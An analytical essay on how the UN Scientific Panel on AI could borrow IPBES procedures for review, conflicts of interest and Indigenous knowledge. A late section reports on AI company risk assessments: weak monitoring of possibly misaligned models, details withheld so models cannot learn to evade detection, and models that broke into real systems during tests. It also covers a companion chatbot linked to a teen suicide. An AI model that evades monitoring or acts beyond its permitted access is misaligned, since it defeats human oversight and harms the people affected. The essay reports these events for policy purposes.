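The first external review is for experts and normally lasts six to eight weeks. The authors then revise their chapters and draft the summary for policymakers, and experts and governments have at least eight weeks to comment on both. Reviewers sign themselves up on the IPBES website. IPBES encourages nominees who were not selected as authors to register, which lets them comment on the drafts.

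Each chapter normally has two review editors, who report to the expert panel. They make sure that the authors consider every substantive comment and that real controversies stay visible in the text. They can't impose changes, because the coordinating lead authors remain responsible for the chapter.

After the plenary accepts a report, IPBES publishes the earlier drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. A critic can then find out whether the authors knew of an objection and what reason they gave for rejecting it. Authors who know that their replies will be public probably think harder before they dismiss a comment. But the replies come out too late to change the report, and IPBES accepts comments only in English. The comments also come from whoever had time to write them, so even thousands of them are not a survey of expert opinion.

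IPBES has quicker routes too, with less checking:

| Product | External review | Minimum time for comments | Role of the plenary at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard assessment | Experts, then experts and governments | Six weeks, then eight | Accepts the chapters and approves the summary |
| Fast-track assessment | One round, experts and governments together | About six weeks | Accepts the chapters and approves the summary |
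| Technical paper, based only on finished assessments | Two rounds, experts and governments together | Six weeks, then four | None |
| Workshop report | None required | None | None |

The fast track saves less time than it seems to. The main work on the business assessment took a little over two years, but one lead author contributed for more than four years, including the scoping, according to AgroParisTech's *Businesses and biodiversity* (2026).

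A workshop report is the quickest of the four. To protect readers, IPBES requires it to list the participants and their affiliations, name its funders, and state whether anyone reviewed it before publication. The report must also open with a prominent notice that the plenary has not endorsed its contents.

### How the UN AI Panel wrote its first report

The UN AI Panel did well on two of the balances that IPBES looks for, gender and region. It has 19 women and 21 men, from all five UN regions, according to the United Nations. It is less balanced by discipline. The short biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page are mostly of computer scientists and engineers. The exceptions include a philosopher, a journalist, a specialist in children's digital rights and an expert on AI governance. The page describes nobody as a lawyer or a political scientist, and the one former chief economist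 now leads work on a language model. This may partly explain why the Panel writes more confidently about training methods than about liability in its brief on the OpenAI incident.

In the three months after its first meeting, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online to produce its preliminary report. Three staff members from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and reported to the Panel on content. Nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies. The Panel calls the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", and its account of the process mentions no external review before publication.

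The Panel's report is closest to what IPBES would class as a workshop report, which a chosen group writes quickly and under its members' own names. There is nothing wrong with publishing one. The Panel lists its members and donors, and makes clear that the report does not represent the UN's views. But the report lacks the plain statement IPBES would require about whether any outsider reviewed it.

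### Is the Panel independent?

When the General Assembly appointed the members, Secretary-General António Guterres promised "rigorous, independent scientific insight" (Euronews, 2026). Five members work for large companies that build or use AI: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Several others have founded smaller firms. No member's biography lists a job at OpenAI or Anthropic, but a Google or Meta employee assessing an incident at OpenAI may still have reasons both to go easy on the industry and to be hard on a competitor.

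A week after the preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the Panel had published no declarations of its members' interests. The Panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. They wrote that this was "not evidence of capture", but that readers were being asked to take the Panel on trust. At the end of the article, they disclose that Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and that the site that published the article has also received Omidyar money.

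Tucker and colleagues also think that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. In IPBES's terms this is mostly bias, and the remedy is a better mix of authors and a published explanation of how they chose their topics. It can also become a conflict of interest. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio is co-president of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit. IPBES asks people to disclose significant roles in non-profit and advocacy groups, but notes that these are not necessarily conflicts.

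*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The article came out four days after the Panel's brief on OpenAI. A tie through a shared donor is weaker evidence of influence than a salary, and it does not show that anyone changed a finding. But readers can't judge how much such a tie matters unless they know who received how much, and on what terms.

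The Panel addressed independence in its preliminary report, which predates Ahmed's article. Each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and UN regulations on the conduct of its experts also apply. These safeguards cover instructions, which are probably a smaller risk than financial interests, since an employee who holds shares in an AI company knows what would hurt the company's value without being told.

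The General Assembly's resolution requires members to disclose conflicts, so declarations may well exist, but the public can't see them. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps its forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. They favour full publication for the Panel, along with recusal rules and pooled funding that no single donor can earmark for a particular product.

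### Excluding company experts or admitting them

The argument for excluding company employees is that nobody would have to wonder whether a finding had been softened for an employer, and the Panel could discuss AI instead of answering questions about its members. The dispute at IPBES was over only two of 63 authors, yet it reached *Nature*.

Exclusion would harm an AI panel more than it would have harmed IPBES, though. University scientists can test pesticides on bees without asking Bayer, but few people outside the leading AI companies have trained a frontier model or seen one of its safety evaluations from the inside. A panel without them may misread what the companies publish. Exclusion also might not remove all company ties, since academics may have consulting contracts, shares or company grants.

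Disclosing conflicts of interest lets a panel keep experts who have them, but readers must then work out how far to discount a chapter. Company employees may also know decisive facts about a model that they are not free to share. According to Geneva Environment Network's *Procedures for Addressing Conflicts of Interest* (2023), governments planning a similar panel on chemicals wanted it to manage conflicts of interest and to "safeguard commercially sensitive information".

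Recusal lies between the two. Experts who advise under the Convention on Biological Diversity promise in writing to withdraw from the relevant discussions or decisions if a conflict of interest is established. This suits the UN AI Panel, whose members already have three-year appointments. If all five large-company employees withdrew from a finding about a leading AI developer, 35 members would be left to agree on it. The five could still explain how training works, answer questions and comment on the draft like any other reviewer.

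IPBES gets this kind of help from contributing authors, who supply text or data for part of a chapter without formal nomination and don't normally fill in a conflict-of-interest form. An AI panel that used company staff this way would need to require the form, and should publish each contributor's name, employer and contribution. It would also need someone other than the members to rule on members' conflicts, because a committee drawn from only forty people who meet constantly would find it hard to be strict with colleagues.

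### A review timetable for a yearly report

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that the Panel's working groups report every six months, with preliminary drafts open to the public, and that the annual report build on these. IPBES keeps its drafts confidential until after acceptance. Public drafts carry the risk that journalists will report them as findings, but they suit a field in which a year's delay makes much of the evidence stale. Combined with IPBES's review rules, the proposal could work like this:

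| Months before the annual Dialogue | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 to 10 | The Panel publishes an outline and its members' interests, and recruits outside reviewers and two review editors per chapter |
| 10 to 7 | Working groups write their drafts |
| 7 to 5½ | Anyone who registers can comment on the public drafts for six weeks |
| 5½ to 4 | Authors revise the chapters and draft the summary |
| 4 to 3 | Experts and governments comment on both for four weeks |
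| 3 to 1 | Authors finish the text and answer every comment, and review editors report on how they did so |
| Last month | Translation, then publication of the report with all comments and replies |

This allows ten weeks for comments, the same as for an IPBES technical paper and four weeks less than the minimum for a standard assessment. Governments would comment on the same terms as everyone else, and the Panel could reject their proposals if it publicly explained why. According to the United Nations, the Panel briefs the General Assembly up to twice a year, and it could present the first drafts at one of those briefings.

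Thematic briefs need a faster review. The Panel could give a few named outsiders a week to review the draft, including at least one who is likely to dislike its framing. It could then publish an advance version, take comments for four weeks, and publish a final version.

The next annual report is due in May 2027, too soon for the full schedule. There is still time for one round of review on the IPBES fast-track model, with a draft in mid-January, comments until the end of February, revision in March and translation in April. If that round drew as many comments as the IPBES business assessment did, each of the forty members would have about 150 to answer in March.

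## How IPBES brings in Indigenous and local knowledge

The IPBES rules for choosing authors and reviewing drafts suit people who publish papers, fill in application forms and comment in English. Many people who know a great deal about nature do none of these things. A herder may know how a pasture has changed over two generations even though no one wrote it down, and a community may pass on the rules of its fishery in songs or ceremonies.

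IPBES's member governments adopted a procedure for working with Indigenous and local knowledge in March 2017 (decision IPBES-5/1). The *Approach to recognizing and working with indigenous and local knowledge* (2017) has four phases: agreeing on the questions, gathering the evidence, reviewing the drafts, and sharing the results with communities.

The procedure also names three groups of people. *Indigenous and local knowledge holders* have knowledge from their own community. *Indigenous and local knowledge experts* also come from such communities, and know about the issues more widely. *Experts on indigenous and local knowledge* need not come from such a community, and might be anthropologists. The last two names are easy to confuse, but the difference matters because an assessment can have several experts *on* Indigenous knowledge and no Indigenous authors.

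### What the pollination assessment taught

IPBES finished its pollination assessment in 2016, before it had this procedure. In a later review of its own methods, IPBES (2023) counted one dialogue workshop with communities for that assessment. There was no open call for contributions, no group of authors responsible for Indigenous knowledge, and no IPBES material for communities at the end. (The Australian research agency CSIRO and SwedBio, a programme at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, produced some instead.)

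Communities' evidence still reached the summary for policymakers, including in its message about traditional governance and land tenure. But the knowledge holders had no part in writing that summary, according to SwedBio's *Synthesise while acknowledging diverging evidence*. Other people decided what to conclude from their evidence. A separate dialogue later took the findings back to the Indigenous contributors.

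The 2017 procedure drew on this experience and on the dialogues that IPBES held in 2016 for its four regional assessments, as *Working with indigenous, local and scientific knowledge in assessments of nature* explains. The paper is by Hill, Adem and colleagues, several of whom had roles in IPBES but wrote in a personal capacity. One of its lessons is to hold workshops on a community's own territory, where outsiders can see the knowledge in use. At Hin Lad Nai in northern Thailand, for example, international experts learned about pollinators by walking through the landscape.

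### From the first questions to the last draft

Authors and communities are supposed to agree on an assessment's main questions during scoping. IPBES suggests three broad ones: what communities contribute to the care of nature and to a good quality of life, what undermines those contributions, and which policies would strengthen communities' part in governing nature. For the values assessment, participants discussed how to frame the questions at a two-day workshop in Paris in March 2019.

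These questions are one-sided because they leave out whether a customary practice harms nature, although Hill and colleagues accept that both science and Indigenous knowledge include practices that do. An assessment team can adapt the questions and should probably add one about such harm.

Each assessment gives responsibility for Indigenous and local knowledge to a liaison group of authors with relevant expertise, drawn from its various chapters. The group develops the questions, brings the evidence together and checks that the text reflects different knowledge systems. In the transformative change assessment, it also had to make sure that Indigenous knowledge appeared in individual chapters and in narratives running through the report (IPBES, 2025).

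Authors search journals, grey literature and maps for Indigenous and local knowledge. They may also use songs, dances, rituals, artworks and documentaries if someone has recorded them and readers can find and cite the recording. This condition lets sceptical readers check the source, but it excludes knowledge that exists only in memory or practice. IPBES can't record that knowledge itself, because its assessments don't include primary research. It can only encourage partner organisations to do so.

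IPBES introduced an open call for contributions with the Global Assessment of 2019. Anyone can contribute, but respondents in the 2023 review said that chapter teams had too few people working on Indigenous knowledge, so submissions could go unprocessed or be included unsystematically.

IPBES holds dialogue workshops where authors meet community representatives and experts, in person or online, to discuss an assessment's scope and drafts. Authors who answered IPBES's survey gave only these workshops the top rating, "highly effective".

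**Reviewing drafts.** Community members can comment on drafts online or at a workshop. For the values assessment, IPBES (2021) held a four-day online workshop on the second draft of the chapters and the draft summary for policymakers. This partly fixed the fault in the pollination assessment, because communities could now comment on the summary before governments approved it. Governments still made the final decision at a plenary, where communities have very limited ways to take part.

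After an assessment, IPBES produces summaries and webinars for communities. Community members in the survey found both "very useful", and one remarked that few people in communities may read the full chapters. Community members were less happy with communication during the assessment. People who had attended a workshop or sent in material often couldn't tell what the authors had done with their contributions.

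### Free, prior and informed consent

Communities have reasons to be careful about what they share with scientists. Hill and colleagues list risks that communities see in such work, including theft of knowledge, unfair division of the benefits and worsening of existing inequalities. For instance, a company could use a published account of a medicinal plant without owing the community anything.

The main protection is free, prior and informed consent, a community's right to agree or refuse before others use its knowledge or land. Valette and Sucharitakul define each term in *The rights of Indigenous Peoples and local communities in Global Biodiversity Negotiations*. "Free" means without coercion. "Prior" means the community has enough time to decide in its own way. "Informed" means the community knows what the project is and how it could affect people and ecosystems. "Consent" includes the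 right to say no, so the principle amounts to a veto and goes further than consultation.

Indigenous rights advocates developed the principle of free, prior and informed consent, which now appears in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. People apply it mostly to projects on land, such as mines, logging and carbon schemes, but IPBES also applies it to knowledge. Under the 2017 procedure, IPBES seeks consent "as appropriate" before accessing Indigenous and local knowledge, and should not carry out activities that would prejudice communities' rights or interests.

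Consent works best at the dialogue workshops, where IPBES can ask the people concerned in person. Respondents to the 2023 survey described the procedures there as very well developed. Consent is harder to get for material in a published ethnography. The researcher may never have asked the community's permission, and an IPBES author who finds the book forty years later has no obvious person to ask. The words "as appropriate" leave it unclear whether the author must try to get consent.

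The complaint about poor feedback is also relevant to consent. People who agree to share something need to know how authors will use it, but at the time of a workshop the authors may not know yet. Once a draft exists, IPBES could show participants the passages that use their contributions.

Governments disagree about whether the right to consent belongs to Indigenous Peoples alone or also to local communities. Delegates debated this heatedly at the February 2026 plenary as they went through the business assessment line by line. Valette and Sucharitakul, who wrote about the session, put the number of Indigenous people at 476 million and members of local communities at a further 2 billion.

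They favour the wider reading. Some communities have held their land by custom for generations but don't call themselves Indigenous, either because the state has no such category or the label carries a stigma. These communities can still lose their land. But in *Indigenous Peoples and local communities as agents of transformative change for sustainability*, Reyes-García, Nelson and colleagues warn against conflating the rights and status of the two groups. International law recognises specific rights of Indigenous Peoples, and a government that dislikes those rights might find it convenient to fold them into a vaguer category.

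The dispute seems easier to settle for knowledge than for land, because an assessment author can ask both groups for permission without taking a view on who owns a forest.

### The Global Assessment as a test

The Global Assessment was the first big test of the 2017 procedure. It introduced a liaison group, an open call, and materials for communities. It had no dialogue with communities at the scoping stage, and IPBES counts only one workshop of a day or more specifically for the assessment.

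McElwee and colleagues reviewed the experience in *How ecological assessments can benefit from engagement with Indigenous and local knowledge* (The Applied Ecologist, 2020). They concluded that an assessment needs a deliberate framework for this work from the start, links to networks of people with different worldviews, and extra money and time. They thought that, in return, assessors could identify trends through a wider range of indicators and better understand how natural and cultural systems shape each other.

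The 2023 review shows more clearly where money is needed. A university may let a professor spend part of the working week on IPBES, but many community members have no employer to give them that time. IPBES also doesn't pay for travel by experts from its "Western Europe and Others" group of countries. That rule makes sense for a professor in Stockholm or Auckland, but much less sense for a Sámi herder from Sweden or a Māori fisher from New Zealand, who may have no institution to support them even though they live in rich countries.

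IPBES tried to measure the results by counting the sentences in each summary for policymakers that specifically discuss Indigenous peoples, local communities or their knowledge. It reported a clear increase from the Global Assessment onwards. But the summaries differ a lot in length, so the last column below divides IPBES's counts by its word totals.

| Assessment | Liaison group and open call | Workshops of a day or more | Sentences in the summary | Sentences per 1,000 words |
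|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollination (2016) | No | 1 | 28 | 2.2 |
| Four regional assessments (2018) | No | 1 or 2 each | 108 in total | 1.9 |
| Land degradation (2018) | No | 0 | 25 | 1.5 |
| Global Assessment (2019) | Yes | 1 | 70 | 2.9 |
| Sustainable use of wild species (2022) | Yes | 3 | 105 | 5.5 |
| Values (2022) | Yes | 3 | 70 | 3.9 |

The increase is still there, but for the Global Assessment it is smaller than the raw counts suggest. Its summary has two and a half times as many of these sentences as the pollination summary, but only about a third more per word. The largest increase came in 2022, when IPBES added scoping dialogues and went from one workshop to three. The workshops may not be the reason, because the assessment with the highest figure was about how people fish, hunt and gather wild species, a subject that would be hard to cover without discussing communities at length.

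Counting sentences also can't separate what communities know from what other people write about them. IPBES's own example of a sentence that counts states that customary governance contributes to conservation, which a political scientist could have written without ever meeting a knowledge holder.

The survey in the same review is more informative, although it is small and its results are probably too favourable. Sixteen community members and 18 authors answered at least part of it. All of them had taken part in IPBES work, so the survey misses people who stayed away or gave up, and the IPBES task force on Indigenous and local knowledge was in effect reviewing itself. Even so, the authors were fairly critical. They thought they had covered the state of biodiversity and what communities do for nature well, but values and spirituality, rights and justice, and policymaking less well. They rated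 their use of artworks, songs and poems as "slightly" effective.

This is perhaps unsurprising, since a statement that a fish has become scarce, whoever makes it, fits more easily into a scientific chapter than a statement that people have duties towards the fish.

### Indigenous authors in the values assessment

The values assessment covered the different ways people value nature and the methods for studying them, so its organisers had more reason than most to involve people who don't see nature as a stock of goods. Besides the three workshops, a team of Indigenous scholars and other specialists from the Global South wrote about Indigenous and local knowledge in one of the assessment's main chapters.

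*Making Room for Meaningful Inclusion of Indigenous and Local Knowledge* (2025), written by members of that team, describes their experience as proof of the value of including communities and recommends that future assessments involve them actively. An author can argue with the rest of the chapter team over a sentence, while a workshop participant gives evidence and waits to see how it is used.

Few community members apply to be IPBES authors, though, which respondents to the IPBES survey blamed on scientific frameworks, quantitative methods and the use of English. Those who do join have to be comfortable with academic writing, so authorship favours Indigenous people who are already scholars. Authors who worked on Indigenous knowledge, whatever their background, often had to justify their methods to colleagues whose own methods nobody questioned. This added to their workload, and respondents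 thought it might put Indigenous authors off.

The reference list also changed less than the team did. In *Geographic and epistemic pluralism in the sources of evidence*, Guibrunet, González-Jiménez and colleagues (2024) examined a random sample of 1,682 of the 13,067 documents cited in the second draft. Most were academic works in English from Western Europe, Canada and the United States. All of the researchers had worked on the assessment, four of them as co-chairs, so they had little reason to exaggerate how narrow its sources were.

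Relying on papers has some advantages, since they are archived and searchable, and reviewers have agreed ways to judge them. Reference counts are also a poor measure of influence, because a single workshop report could change a chapter more than a hundred routine citations. Still, an assessment that relies on journals will have the same gaps as the journals. For the transformative change assessment, a review drew on 4.2 million documents to see which groups they described as driving change. Reyes-García and colleagues report that, of the documents that named any such group, about 30% mentioned business, 12% mentioned local communities and 2.1% mentioned Indigenous Peoples. An author who simply followed this literature would read about business some fourteen times as often as about Indigenous Peoples.

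### One idea from a workshop to print

At one of the same assessment's dialogues, a representative of the Sámi Council explained *birgejupmi*, a guide to living in which people take only what they need and respect nature's capacity to renew itself. Participants in the dialogues also stressed that the sectors responsible for nature's decline most needed to transform, implying that some communities already practiced the way of living that the assessment encouraged in others.

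The assessment identified five roles for people who bring about transformative change: creating an innovation, adopting it, raising awareness, unlocking wider shifts, and influencing the powerful. These roles do not fit every case well. Someone who already lives by *birgejupmi* is not creating an innovation, and "raising awareness" does not quite describe a community blocking a pipeline.

Reyes-García and colleagues built on three years of work by the assessment's own Indigenous knowledge group. They argued that the five roles mostly suit people who work within the dominant system, and proposed five others, including "being change", resisting exploitation and defending rights. A scientific journal published their list in 2026, after the assessment was finished.

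So the idea survived in a journal article, but officials who consult the assessment will find the original five roles and won't see the alternative unless they know about the article. *Knowing And Unknowing Transformative Change* (2026) is harsher, arguing that the assessment marginalised Indigenous and other alternative ways of thinking and so produced ignorance about its subject. That seems too strong, given that the assessment held three dialogues and gave a group of authors three years for the task. Its weakness came at the end, in the choice of the five roles.

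### Lost context and the problem of speaking for others

A summary for policymakers is poorly suited to knowledge that depends on its setting. Hill and colleagues describe scientific projects that took Indigenous knowledge out of its cultural context and condensed it until it lost its original meaning and the community could no longer test or adapt it. For example, a rule against fishing in a certain bay may depend on who has the authority to lift it and what signs they look for before doing so. If an assessment reports only that the community "uses seasonal closures", a government might copy the closure without the conditions that made it work.

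IPBES balances large-scale synthesis with detailed cases from different places, and authors in the survey thought that case studies worked well. SwedBio suggests producing more than one result from the same evidence, such as a video or a management plan alongside the report, so that no single perspective dominates. That would help communities, but governments would still negotiate and quote the summary.

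Another problem is that a few people speak for many. A workshop has room for perhaps a few dozen participants, and there are thousands of Indigenous peoples and local communities. Guibrunet and colleagues acknowledge that the more powerful or vocal of these may be over-represented. An early critique of IPBES, *Biodiversity Governance*, argued that it was risky to assume a global assessment could include a variety of Indigenous groups and use their knowledge well. Part of its objection was that IPBES's formal, diplomatic procedures seemed badly suited to talking across cultures.

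IPBES has dealt with this mainly by limiting what it claims a workshop shows. Its workshop reports include a notice that the text tries to reflect only the participants' views. The notice is honest, but it gets left out when the evidence is used elsewhere. When a remark from one Sámi representative becomes a line about "Indigenous Peoples", the reader can't tell how many people it came from. Naming the people or place each time would add only a few words.

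Some Indigenous critics want a larger change. According to Future Earth's *Indigenous Inclusion in Science-Policy*, Kyle Whyte, an Indigenous philosopher who opened the 2023 plenary, said that communities must be able to "institute knowledge systems at IPBES". On this view, communities should run part of the process rather than only give input. Respondents to the IPBES survey suggested similar changes, including an advisory group of community members for every assessment, a separate chapter on Indigenous knowledge, or an assessment based entirely on that knowledge. A separate chapter would let its authors give a coherent account in their own terms, but it would also make it easier for everyone else to leave the subject to them, which the liaison groups exist to prevent. The advisory group looks like the safest option to try first.

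### The multiple evidence base

*Connecting Diverse Knowledge Systems for Enhanced Ecosystem Governance* (Tengö, Brondizio and colleagues, 2014) proposes a multiple evidence base, in which each knowledge system's claims are checked within that system, mainly by its own standards, before anyone compares them with claims from another. This is meant to avoid two mistakes. Suppose hunters report fewer geese while biologists' counts show no change. An assessor who treats the counts as the test will drop the hunters' report, while one who is anxious to be inclusive may print it without asking how the hunters know.

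They contrast this with two other ways of combining knowledge:

- In *integration*, one system absorbs parts of another after testing them by its own methods, as when scientists ran laboratory trials on traditional fishing poisons.
- In *co-production*, people from different systems work together at every stage, including the checking.

The multiple evidence base approach treats knowledge systems in parallel. It puts their results side by side, including where they contradict each other, in what Tengö and colleagues call an "enriched picture".

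An assessor who checks claims by a community's own standards can still reject some of them. At a workshop in Guna Yala, Panama, participants described how communities test knowledge through experiments, long experience, review by their own experts and collective cross-examination. An assessor can therefore ask who in the community checked a claim and how, much as they would ask whether a paper was peer reviewed.

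The approach works well where people have observed different parts of the same thing. Tengö and colleagues cite research on foxes and snow geese in Nunavut, in the Canadian Arctic. Inuit knowledge and scientific studies covered different seasons and areas, and they complemented each other more on foxes than on geese. In studies of hunted wildlife in Canada and New Zealand, hunters knew about longer periods and extreme events, while scientists could measure more precisely and test causes over larger areas. The imaginary hunters and biologists might likewise have been watching different marshes.

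These cases are fairly easy, however. In one, on fish off British Columbia, researchers combined the knowledge of local fishers, fishery managers and scientists and found no contradictions. The approach is less useful when both sides have checked their claims carefully and still disagree about the same marsh in the same month. Tengö and colleagues grant that testing by scientists can be respectful and even empowering, as the trials of fishing poisons show, and suggest that the people involved should decide together which approach to use.

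Others have found the same gap. *Environmental evidence in action* points out that systematic reviewers judge a study by questions such as whether it has a suitable comparison group and whether anyone has replicated it. Those questions don't fit much Indigenous knowledge, and reviewers have not agreed on alternatives. Guibrunet and colleagues say IPBES has found it hard to include non-scientific work partly because guidelines for judging it are lacking.

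Tengö returned to the problem twelve years later in *Unpacking the task of synthesis when weaving knowledge systems for biodiversity assessments* (Tengö, Díaz-Reviriego and colleagues, 2026), with a partly different team who had taken part in three IPBES assessments. By then the approach had five tasks: to mobilise knowledge, translate it, negotiate over it, synthesise it and apply it. The team considers synthesis probably the hardest. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *International biodiversity day* (2026), the variety of knowledge is often lost at this stage because authors have to reduce a large amount of material to a few key messages.

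They suggest publishing majority and minority messages, so that authors need not force a disagreement into one sentence. They also suggest framing analysis, which means examining how each side has defined the problem before arguing about the answer. They want communities to help govern the process, and they offer their advice to the second Global Assessment, which has just begun. Minority messages are the most useful of these ideas for the geese, since a reader would learn that hunters and biologists disagree and what evidence each group relies on.

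In 2017, the governments also listed scale as a difficulty. Most Indigenous knowledge is about particular places, while IPBES reports on regions and the world. A community can vouch for what its members know about their own forest but has no way to check a statement about all forests, which is a new claim that needs to be checked separately.

### The 80% claim

For years, people at the United Nations and the World Bank and in prestigious scientific journals repeated that Indigenous territories hold 80% of the world's biodiversity. In 2024 Álvaro Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the figure had no basis. They traced it to misquotations and poorly summarised research, according to a press release carried by Pressenza.

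The multiple evidence base does not justify the 80% figure. The figure was a global statistic about Indigenous lands, not Indigenous knowledge in the IPBES sense, because no community could have learned it from living on its own land. Somebody should therefore have asked the ordinary scientific questions, including what the 80% was a percentage of. It could mean species, individual animals and plants, or areas rich in species, and the answers would differ. Many species also live both inside and outside Indigenous territories, so even a careful count of species would not divide neatly into 80 and 20.

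The number probably lasted because it supported a cause that many conservation researchers and officials shared, and anyone who questioned it risked looking hostile to Indigenous rights. Some Indigenous representatives doubted the figure. A few still used it, aware of its faults, while others avoided endorsing it but said little for fear of harming their own advocacy. A reviewer who asked only scientists whether the figure was acceptable would have missed some of the best-informed critics.

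Fernández-Llamazares, who had written many articles on what Indigenous Peoples do for biodiversity and later joined Tengö in the work on synthesis, argued that the case for Indigenous territories is strong enough without the number. Reyes-García and colleagues now write that "a considerable portion" of the world's biodiversity is on lands and in waters that Indigenous Peoples and local communities own, manage, use or occupy, and that nature is declining more slowly on their lands than elsewhere. This wording is less catchy than the number, but a government that checks the sources will not find that they were misquoted.

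## Evidence an AI panel cannot find in published papers

An AI panel that read only papers would miss evidence for much the same reasons as IPBES did. Some employees of AI companies know how a model behaved before its release but have promised their employer not to talk about it. A nurse who notices that a translation app has garbled a dosage is unlikely to write a paper about it. Indigenous communities may know how AI systems handle their languages, and they have claims over the recordings and texts that developers want for training. IPBES's procedure for Indigenous and local knowledge is a reasonable starting point for gathering evidence from all of these people, but it is poorly suited to evidence from inside companies.

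### What evaluators see inside AI companies

Anthropic publishes regular assessments of the risks its Claude models pose. Its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models at "low", up from "very low" in February. The public version leaves out some of the evidence, but Anthropic gave a fuller version to the evaluation organisation METR.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the "low" rating as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They had also read examples that the public version omits, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A panel that relied on the public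 version would therefore have overrated the monitoring and passed the mistake on to governments.

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public report partly to keep them out of the training data of future models, which might learn from them how to avoid detection. Commercial reasons are harder for a public body to accept. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with redactions "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who trust METR's honesty can't tell whether they would have interpreted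 it the same way.

The October reviewers had worked on worse terms. They saw only the internal risk report, and Anthropic could have cut any passage or vetoed the whole review, but it cut nothing. The November team saw far more but lost most of its best evidence. Evaluators with more access also see more that the company wants to keep secret, so a review may be free of cuts simply because the reviewers saw very little.

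An AI panel should seek a concession that METR obtained, which lets METR tell readers whether a company has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR included the same kind of statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study that used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Access is improving, at least at one company. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic had given six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis. The November redactions show that a company can still remove a lot without a veto.

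Preparing material for outside evaluators can uncover evidence before the evaluators read any of it. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

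Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that nobody can base safety standards on opaque judgement. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. Opaque judgement is a bigger problem for the UN AI Panel than for METR, because when the panel cites METR, it asks governments to trust METR's judgement second-hand.

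Still, the Panel shouldn't ignore confidential evidence, and it can rely more on evidence that reflects badly on the company providing it. Anthropic had no reason to invent examples that made its own monitoring look weak. But a company gains if people believe its model is safe, so the Panel should want confidential evidence of safety made public before it reassures anyone.

### People who live with the failures

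The UN AI Panel's preliminary report mentions medical mistranslations in Tigrinya, a language that millions of people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A developer who can't read Tigrinya sees only fluent text, and a patient who can't read the original has no reason to doubt the translation. A health worker who knows both languages is the most likely to notice the error, and needs somewhere to report it.

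People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that AI development and testing cover only a small fraction of them. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text, and most evidence about AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings. If few papers report failures in Tigrinya, we can infer very little about how often those failures happen. Safeguards may also miss local kinds of harm. The Panel's example is an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language.

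The Panel did use testimony from one affected family. A mother told a congressional hearing about the death of her 14-year-old son, who took his own life after an AI companion drew him into an intense fantasy relationship. By her account, the system did not suggest professional help or alert anyone when he disclosed his distress. The Panel could cite her because she had spoken at a public hearing. A parent in a country without such hearings may have equally good evidence but no public record for the Panel to cite, much as IPBES authors can use a song only if someone has recorded it.

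Her testimony can establish much about what the system wrote and what it failed to do, especially if the messages survive. It can't show how many other users have been harmed, or what would have happened without the chatbot. The Panel says only that recent lawsuits *allege* that such products contributed to self-harm and suicide. Testimony like this belongs in a report as a case, alongside whatever figures exist.

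The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of AI incidents, and the European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious ones. These could help, but an English-language form won't reach many Tigrinya speakers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to deepen its evidence base through consultations, which could include a short form in many languages. People reporting a mistranslation would enter the original text, the output, the name of the product and the date. Two other speakers could then translate the output back without seeing the original. If both translations give the wrong dose, the Panel could publish the finding.

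### Indigenous data and the CARE principles

More data would probably improve translation into many small languages, but some communities don't want to hand it over. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, set out the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, a community should gain from the use of its data and have a say in that use, and the people who work with the data must answer to the community and put its rights and wellbeing first.

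Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, put similar ideas into practice. It built Māori speech recognition from recordings that speakers contributed, and it licenses the data on its own terms.

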